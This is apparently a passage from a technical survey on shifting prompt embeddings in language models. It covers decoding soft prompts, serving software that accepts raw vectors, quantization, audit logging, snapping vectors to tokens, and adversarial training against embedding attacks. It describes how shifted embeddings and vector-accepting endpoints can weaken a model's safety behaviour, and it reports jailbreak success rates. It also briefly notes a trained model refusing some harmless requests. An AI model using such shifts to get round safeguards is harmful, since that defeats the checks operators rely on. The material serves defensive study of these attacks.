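where v is the trained vector, a is the anchor's embedding and b is the embedding of the nearest other token. The researchers trained embeddings for every combination of 40 concepts, ten anchors, three models and four values of δ, or 4,800 cases.

At δ = 0.5, the vector stays within the anchor's safe radius, so it always decodes to the anchor under Euclidean distance. The TIDE and TSA algorithms do not guarantee this.

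Performance improved as δ rose to 0.5 and then levelled off, so leaving the anchor's cell did not help further. At δ = 0.5, performance also did not clearly differ between anchors that named the concept and anchors that were unrelated words. Stable Diffusion drew a vase from a vector whose nearest token was "cat". These results are better evidence than the GPT-2 comparison that vectors in a small region around one word can produce many behaviours, although they come from models that process short descriptions of images.

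The change built up over many layers. The researchers trained a vector near "strawberry" to make Stable Diffusion draw a sombrero, then cut off the model's text encoder, which processes the prompt, after different numbers of layers. The model drew strawberries when they used only the early layers and a sombrero when they used all 24.

Trabucco and colleagues then tested whether a vector trained in one model works in another. They fitted a linear map between the models' embedding spaces on more than 40,000 shared words. The embeddings of ordinary words kept nearly all their performance after transfer, but the trained vectors usually did not. Even with no limit on distance, vectors trained for detection reached at most 30% of the performance of vectors trained directly for image generation. The most successful transfer, from classification to generation on common objects, reached 84%.

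Randomly shifted word embeddings also transferred well, so using vectors outside the embedding table doesn't by itself seem to cause the transfer failure. Trabucco and colleagues conclude that the trained shifts resemble adversarial attacks on one particular model. The random shifts had a fixed scale and did not match the trained ones in length, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of direction from that of distance.

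### Improving a written prompt without changing its words

The decoded text can also describe the task correctly while the vectors have a much larger effect than the text alone. *EmbedGrad* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) started from written instructions such as "please reason step by step" and trained their embeddings on labeled examples. At test time, the model received the trained vectors followed by the ordinary embeddings of a new question.

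On the mathematics test Math500, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 14.74% to 58.96% and that of the 7-billion-parameter version from 56.18% to 65.34%. Smaller models also generally gained more on other tasks. On questions about causes, for example, a 14-billion-parameter model improved only from 69.47% to 71.58%.

The small mathematics model's accuracy may have jumped mostly because the trained vectors helped it finish its answers, with little improvement in its reasoning. Before training, it solved 9% of the easiest problems and 10% of the hardest, which suggests that something other than difficulty was limiting its accuracy. In more than two thirds of its failed solutions, it repeated its last phrase until it ran out of space. After training, these loops nearly disappeared, and the model solved 86% of the easiest problems and 34% of the hardest.

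Hou and colleagues checked the tokens by taking the dot product of each trained vector with every token embedding and applying softmax. The original token always came first, with a probability above 0.95. That probability is hard to interpret without the vectors' lengths. If about 150,000 other tokens have dot products near zero, the original token needs a dot product of about 15 to reach 0.95. An unaltered embedding would need a length of nearly 4 to have that dot product with itself, so either Qwen's embeddings are longer than those estimated for Llama or training made the vectors much longer.

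Hou and colleagues interpret the unchanged tokens as a sign that training preserved the prompt's meaning, and see this as an advantage in fields such as medicine. But GPT-2's news-sorting prompt would pass the same test even though it decoded to an instruction about combining facts, so the test doesn't distinguish a refined instruction from a replaced one. Hou and colleagues leave to future work whether the trained vectors work in other models.

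A more recent experiment separates the effect of the words from the effect of the shift. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a soft prompt of 256 vectors to make a 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model imitate a version of itself that had undergone reinforcement learning on mathematics. The soft prompt raised the original model's accuracy from 76.5% to 89.7%, close to the 90.2% of the version it imitated.

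KL divergence measured the gap between the two models' next-token probabilities, with 0 meaning the distributions were identical. The trained vectors closed 86.8% of this gap. Before training, when the vectors were embeddings of randomly chosen tokens, they closed 2%. Written instructions to question and check each result closed at most 2.1%, although checking results is the main habit the soft prompt seems to have taught.

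Across soft prompts for six models, between 84% and 100% of the trained vectors were still nearest to their starting token. The vectors had typically turned 70 to 75 degrees in five of the models, but less than three degrees in the GPT-OSS model, perhaps because its embeddings are so long. Nearly all of the effect came from the shift. This helps answer, at least in this case, how much the shift matters, a question left open by Lester and colleagues' 2021 soft prompts, which also tended to stay nearest to their starting words. Again, each new model needs newly trained vectors.

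### Are the nearest tokens ever a faithful description?

*Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) suggests judging how faithful a decoded prompt is by measuring the distance between the trained vectors and the embeddings of their decoded tokens, comparing the outputs that the two produce, or comparing their performance on a task. Wayward prompts can score well on distance but badly on both outputs and task performance.

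The most direct check is to replace each vector with the embedding of its nearest token and run the model again. For the prompts in TIDE and TSA, the result is known because the replacement restores the original prompt, which had already produced the toxic or harmful text.

Nearest tokens are sometimes informative. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), researchers trained soft prompts for models that process both images and text. When they replaced each trained vector with its nearest text token or image patch, the model kept most of its improvement. Distance alone therefore can't show whether a prompt's nearest tokens are informative, so each prompt has to be tested.

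Another approach is to ignore the tokens and read the vectors the model computes from the prompt. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2025) do this with InSPEcT, a method they present in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*. They run the model on a soft prompt and save the vectors from one layer. They then give the same model a second prompt, which describes a few other tasks and ends with a row of x's. At a chosen layer, they replace the vectors for the x's with the saved ones and let the model continue the text. If the saved vectors carry information about the task, the continuation may describe it.

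For a soft prompt trained to classify film reviews, one continuation was "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive, negative, or neutral". The best descriptions named every class and shared most of their words with a correct description. Descriptions were generally more accurate for soft prompts that were longer or performed better.

The researchers also used InSPEcT to find shortcuts that they had not deliberately trained for. They trained soft prompts on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which certain words happen to go with certain answers, and then used InSPEcT to describe the features each soft prompt relied on. When a description included one of these words, the model tended to overuse the answer that goes with it. On average, the model showed no such tendency when the word was missing from the description.

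But an accurate description doesn't capture everything a soft prompt does. When Ramati and colleagues used some of the descriptions as written prompts, accuracy fell from 90% to 75% on film reviews, from 96% to 62% on subjective and objective sentences, and from 95% to 8.4% on news topics. Guessing among the four news topics would give about 25%, so the model was probably not answering with the required labels. The researchers intend the descriptions as explanations rather than replacements, but this makes it harder to check whether they are complete.

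Choosing the layers is a practical problem because most pairs give nonsense, according to Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has 1,024 pairs, and trying them all takes about 25 minutes per task. On their broad collection of language tasks, the best pair used vectors saved from layer 22 of 32. That is consistent with the strawberry experiment, in which the early layers still mostly reflected the original word.

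Kongsomjit and colleagues instead trained a copy of the model to translate soft prompts into text. On new classification tasks, its translations included 80% of the correct labels, while InSPEcT's output included none. On the broader collection, the translations matched the written task descriptions better than InSPEcT's output did. When used as prompts, the translations kept an average of 32% of the soft prompts' performance.

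The translator learned from descriptions of what each soft prompt was meant to do, so it may miss anything that the soft prompt picked up by accident or that someone hid in it. Ramati and colleagues also used ordinary soft prompts, which they had not trained to decode to misleading text. A sub-lexical perturbation of a user's prompt could be even harder to describe, because the original words also shape the vectors in every layer, and a description might just repeat those words.

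## Who can make such changes, and can a model be trained to resist them?

Anyone who runs a model on their own computer can shift its prompt embeddings, as can users of a service that accepts vectors in place of text, but someone typing into an ordinary chat window can't. Training can make a model harder to manipulate, but it can't remove all sensitivity to shifts that leave each vector closest to its original token's embedding. Replacing each vector with the nearest token embedding removes those shifts, but it breaks soft prompts and image inputs.

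### Who can supply the vectors

With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, the user controls every step of the calculation, including the table lookup. In the TSA method, Saglam and Kalogerias treat the model as a black box and need access only to its input embeddings.

Some services offer this access over a network. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models on a server, accepts vectors through two of its interfaces if the operator turns on a setting, according to its documentation page *Prompt Embedding Inputs*. In the chat interface, a request can mix vectors with text in any message, including the system message, which usually holds the operator's instructions. The documentation tells operators to enable the setting only for trusted users, because vectors of the wrong shape may crash the server. It doesn't mention how correctly shaped vectors could affect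 the answers.

NVIDIA's *prompt embeddings* describes how Dynamo, another serving program, checks the encoding and size of the vectors it receives, then skips both the tokenizer and the embedding table. Neither check compares the vectors with the table. Anyone who can send vectors this way could also try to weaken a model's safety behavior.

For another product, NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* recommends sending vectors to keep confidential text from the server. That protection is weak when the vectors are ordinary rows of the embedding table, as in NVIDIA's code example, because anyone with the same table can match each vector to its token and read the prompt.

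People who distribute altered weights can also shift embeddings by editing rows of the embedding table. This is less flexible than TSA, because a token gets the same altered vector in every prompt, but it also affects users who only type text. Modified copies of models are common. Pappalardo (2026), in *Estimating Silenced Tokens in Quantized LLMs*, counted at least 55.9 million downloads of lower-precision copies of Llama 3.2 1B, compared with 170.9 million of the original. The table isn't a special weakness here, because someone who wants to change a model's behavior this way could just as well edit its other weights.

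### Images and sound

Models that accept images or sound let ordinary users indirectly influence continuous input vectors. Software converts the image or recording into vectors and places them among the text vectors. In vLLM, the tokenized prompt contains placeholder tokens at those positions, according to a forum answer, *How does vllm process multimodal embedding requests*. The placeholders carry none of the image's content.

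A person who uploads a picture can't choose the resulting vectors freely, since they have to come from some set of pixels. But these vectors have no original token to decode back to, so the idea of a sub-lexical perturbation doesn't apply. Keeping the original file solves most of the record-keeping problem, because an auditor can run it through the same software and get the vectors again. This doesn't work if the user sends finished vectors instead, which AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron* suggests doing when another system, such as an image encoder, has already produced them.

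### Shifts that nobody chose

Many models in everyday use already have slightly shifted embeddings because of quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. An 8-bit number has 256 possible values and a 2-bit number has four, so each entry of the embedding table moves to the nearest available value.

Quantizing the embedding table to 8 bits has a tiny effect. In *Quantize, Qualify, Rerank*, Gowda (2026) quantized the table of Gemma 3 12B, which the model uses for both input and output, and tested four versions of the model on translation. Scores of about 65 on one measure changed by at most 0.18, and scores below 6 on another changed by at most 0.04. *Bekko Embedding* (2026) reports that a document-search model's average score over 31 tasks changed by 0.0001.

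*CARVQ* (Gou, Byun and colleagues, 2025) went further and quantized the embedding table to 4, 3 and 2 bits while leaving the layers at full precision. The results table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better.

| Model | 16 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.75 | 9.98 | 11.42 | 181 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.81 | 7.92 | 8.58 | 154 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.24 | 6.26 | 6.33 | 8.65 |
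| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.85 | 6.85 | 6.86 | 7.44 |

Rounding the embeddings of Llama 3.1 8B to 3 bits raised perplexity by only 0.09. If the entries of an embedding follow a normal distribution and each row has its own scale, this rounding moves the vector by about 31% of its length, which is about as far as a TSA step on HarmBench moves each vector by the earlier estimate. The small rise in perplexity fits the earlier finding that direction matters more than size, since rounding errors would not be expected to point toward any particular output. However, perplexity is an average over many tokens and can hide changes in individual answers.

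In a similar experiment, much of a model's calculation changed while its average benchmark score stayed almost the same. Han, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits*, compressed the additional lookup tables in models such as Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, leaving the ordinary token table alone. At about 2 bits, Qwen's average score over 40 tasks went from 75.6 to 75.5, but the KL divergence between the old and new output distributions was 0.033. For two equally likely tokens, that is like moving from 50% each to about 63% and 37%. In tests of the compressed tables, the routers also selected different experts at 40 to 47% of the positions.

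Rounding can also give two tokens identical vectors. Pappalardo quantized the output tables of several models and found that in Llama 3.2 1B, 8-bit rounding left between 160 and 284 tokens that could never be the single most probable choice, because their rows had become exact copies of other rows. Most were reserved tokens that ordinary text doesn't contain. In one 8-bit version of Qwen2.5 0.5B, however, the same thing happened to 550 of the 2,550 tokens in Thai script, although the model's accuracy on Thai reading questions didn't fall. If someone rounded an input table in the same way, the model would receive the same vector for two different tokens. Two different prompts in the log could then give the model the same input, which is the reverse of a sub-lexical perturbation.

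Fine-tuning can also change the embedding table, but often leaves it fixed. Liu and colleagues kept theirs fixed, arguing that updating it would change what a given shift means from one task to the next. When fine-tuning updates the table, it usually updates the layers as well, so it is hard to tell how much of the change in behavior comes from the embeddings.

### What a log has to record

The token numbers, the weights and the software settings are enough to reconstruct the prompt matrix if a model takes only text, but not if the service also accepts vectors. A prompt sent as vectors may have no token numbers at all. In NVIDIA's example, the text field is empty, and the reported number of prompt tokens may be 0. vLLM records the text of ordinary prompts only at its most detailed logging level, according to a reply on its forum, *Vllm 0.16.0 version log changes*.

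An auditor therefore needs either the vectors or proof that they match the table. Storing the vectors takes much more space than storing the token numbers. For a 142-token prompt in Llama 3.1 8B, the token numbers take up 568 bytes at four bytes each, while the vectors take up about 1.2 million bytes at two bytes per number. A short digital fingerprint of the vectors takes less space, but it can only confirm that a copy is genuine and can't restore the vectors if they are lost.

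The alternative is to check each incoming vector against the table and log the token number if it matches. The match has to be exact, because a check that allowed for rounding differences could also accept perturbed embeddings. Rounding an embedding of length 1 to the bfloat16 format moves it by about 0.0015, and in the attack by Liu and colleagues, the average shift per token was only 0.0013 on two of the six tasks. Rounding to 8 bits moves the vector by about 0.009, and a tolerance that wide would have accepted the average shift on all six tasks.

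Requiring an exact match is reasonable because looking up a token copies a row of the embedding table, though the client needs the same version of the table as the server. The check can't detect an altered table, because every vector still matches the row it came from. To rule out an altered table, an auditor has to compare it with the one the developer published.

### Snapping each vector to the table

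A server can go further and replace every incoming vector with the nearest token embedding. Let N(v) be the embedding nearest to v, and let X′ be a shifted version of the prompt matrix X. If the shift is sub-lexical, each row of X′ is still in the cell of its original token, so N returns the original row each time and

N(X′) = X

The model then receives the same matrix as it would have without the shift. In the earlier example with two numbers per token, a shift might move token A from (2, 0) to (2.5, 0.4). That vector is 0.64 from A and 2.19 from B, so the server replaces it with (2, 0). The server has to use the same rule that defines the cells, which is Euclidean distance here.

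Snapping would undo a shift that stays within the token's cell. A larger shift that leaves the cell would snap to a different token, which could still change the answer but would appear in the log.

For Llama 3.1 8B, snapping adds roughly 7% to the computation needed to process the prompt and nothing to that of generating the answer. Comparing one vector with all 128,256 rows of the model's table takes about 525 million multiplications, while running the model on one token takes about 8 billion.

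Snapping disables more functions, because a service that snaps every vector to the nearest token can do nothing with vectors that it couldn't do with text. Soft prompts would mostly stop working, since snapping often removes what training added. The 256-vector mathematics prompt for GPT-OSS would turn back into something close to the random tokens it started from. An image would become a string of unrelated words.

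A server that needs these functions could snap only the rows that are supposed to represent text. It could accept soft prompts only from an approved list and compute image embeddings itself from the original files. The person who runs the server can still remove the check or shift the vectors after it.

### Training against the worst shift

The usual way to make a network resistant is to train it on the most damaging small shifts. Let θ be the model's trainable weights, E(x) the prompt matrix for text x, y the correct answer and L the model's error. Training looks for weights that solve

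min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(E(x) + Δ), y) ]

The inner part finds the shift Δ, no longer than ε, that causes the largest error. The outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that error. For a weighted sum with weights (3, 4), which have length 5, the worst shift of length 0.1 lowers the result by 0.5. If the correct answer leads by 2, it still leads by 1.5 after the shift. If it leads by 0.3, the shift makes the answer wrong, and training has to increase the lead or reduce the weights' effect.

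There is no such formula for the worst shift in a real model, so Liu and colleagues approximate that shift with PGD, the method behind their main attack, before each weight update. Each PGD step requires a forward and a backward pass through the model, so training with ten steps takes about eleven times as much computation.

Takeru Miyato, Andrew Dai and Ian Goodfellow applied this idea to text classification in 2017. They normalized the embeddings first, because otherwise the model could make a shift of fixed size harmless by lengthening its embeddings. They wanted classifiers to work better on ordinary text, not to stop an attacker, who they assumed would have no access to the embeddings. In 2020, Chen Zhu and colleagues reduced the wasted computation with a method called FreeLB, which uses each backward pass both to search for the worst shift and to collect gradients for updating the weights.

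Liu and colleagues also describe a variant that searches without using the correct answer. It looks for the shift that most changes the output distribution, measured by KL divergence, and trains the model to reduce that change. This is the most direct way to lower a model's sensitivity within a token's cell.

### Results on chat models

For chat models, researchers adapted the objective to harmful requests. The program finds a shift that makes a harmful answer more likely, then trains the model to prefer a safe answer despite that shift. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues tested three such methods, CAT, CAPO and MixAT, in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026). MixAT also trains on altered text.

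They then added their own method, WARDEN, which gives more weight to the examples where the shift does the most damage. Each example's weight is proportional to exp(L/c), where L is its error and c is a chosen constant. For two examples with errors of 1 and 3, the weights are 45% and 55% when c is 10, and 12% and 88% when c is 1.

The table shows selected results. The figures for successful attacks are averages over four kinds of text prompt, from direct requests to prompts optimized by a computer. For WARDEN, each row shows the version with the fewest successful attacks.

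| Model | Training | Successful attacks | Score on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | None added | 85.6% | 100% |
| Zephyr 7B | CAT | 7.5% | 90% |
| Zephyr 7B | CAPO with WARDEN | 12.1% | 47.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | MixAT with WARDEN | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | None added | 85.0% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | CAT | 10.0% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | CAT with WARDEN | 5.6% | 95% |
| Llama 3 8B | None added | 5.0% | 100% |
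| Llama 3 8B | CAT | 6.3% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | CAT with WARDEN | 0% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B | MixAT with WARDEN | 1.3% | 100% |

Training helped most where the original model was weak. Llama 3 already resisted most of the attacks, and CAT alone did not improve it. Adding WARDEN stopped every attack, but the model then failed 14 of 40 simple, harmless requests. Another version of WARDEN kept the model's perfect score on harmless requests but let 4.5% of attacks through. Training usually reduced general knowledge slightly. For example, Zephyr's score on a broad exam fell from 59.1% to 57.1% after CAT. The experiments took at least 1,162 GPU hours.

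The researchers used only 40 harmful requests, so small differences between methods mean little. Because all the attacks were text, the results show that training on embedding shifts can protect a model against text attacks, but not how well the model resists embedding shifts. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, also from 2026, tries to explain mathematically why the protection carries over to text, using a simplified transformer with linear attention.

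The benefit doesn't always appear. *SecPO* (2026) applied the idea to prompt injection, in which text a model is supposed to process contains instructions it shouldn't follow. It trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct against ten adjustable vectors, which started as the embeddings of common words such as "the" and "and". Across six configurations, between 2.2% and 7.0% of injections succeeded after this training, compared with 1.8% after ordinary training on a fixed set of text examples. However, this experiment inserted additional vectors rather than shifting the existing ones.

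The evidence on embedding shifts themselves comes mainly from AdvCL, which recovered only part of the performance lost under attack.

### Why training can't remove the sensitivity

Training can't make a smooth transformer insensitive to every sub-lexical shift. If the output distribution were constant within each token's cell, any two neighboring cells would have the same distribution, because a smooth model's output can't jump at their shared boundary. The same argument extends from cell to cell through the whole vocabulary, so the model would give the same output for every prompt of a given length.

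A useful model therefore has to change its output somewhere inside the cells. Training can only make the output more stable near the token embeddings and move the changes closer to the walls. If two tokens need different answers and their embeddings are 0.63 apart, the model can't keep both answers fixed for all shifts up to 0.4, because some vectors are within 0.4 of both embeddings. Snapping avoids this problem because it makes the jump before the network's first layer.

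### Steering uses the same sensitivity

Removing this sensitivity would also remove a way to make models safer. TSA works by shifting embeddings, so it would have no effect if training made a model's output perfectly stable for shifts as long as TSA's steps. Saglam and Kalogerias argue that people who treat embeddings as passive table entries underestimate how much control embeddings offer.

The training objective affects how serious this conflict is. The variant based on KL divergence discourages any change in the output, including a change from a harmful answer to a refusal. CAT trains the model to prefer the safe answer under shifts that favor the harmful one, so shifts toward safety may still work. Testing this would mean running TSA on models before and after each kind of training.

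Snapping conflicts less with steering, because the operator can snap the vectors it receives from users before applying its own shift. It would have to log the shifted matrix along with the tokens to keep the record complete.
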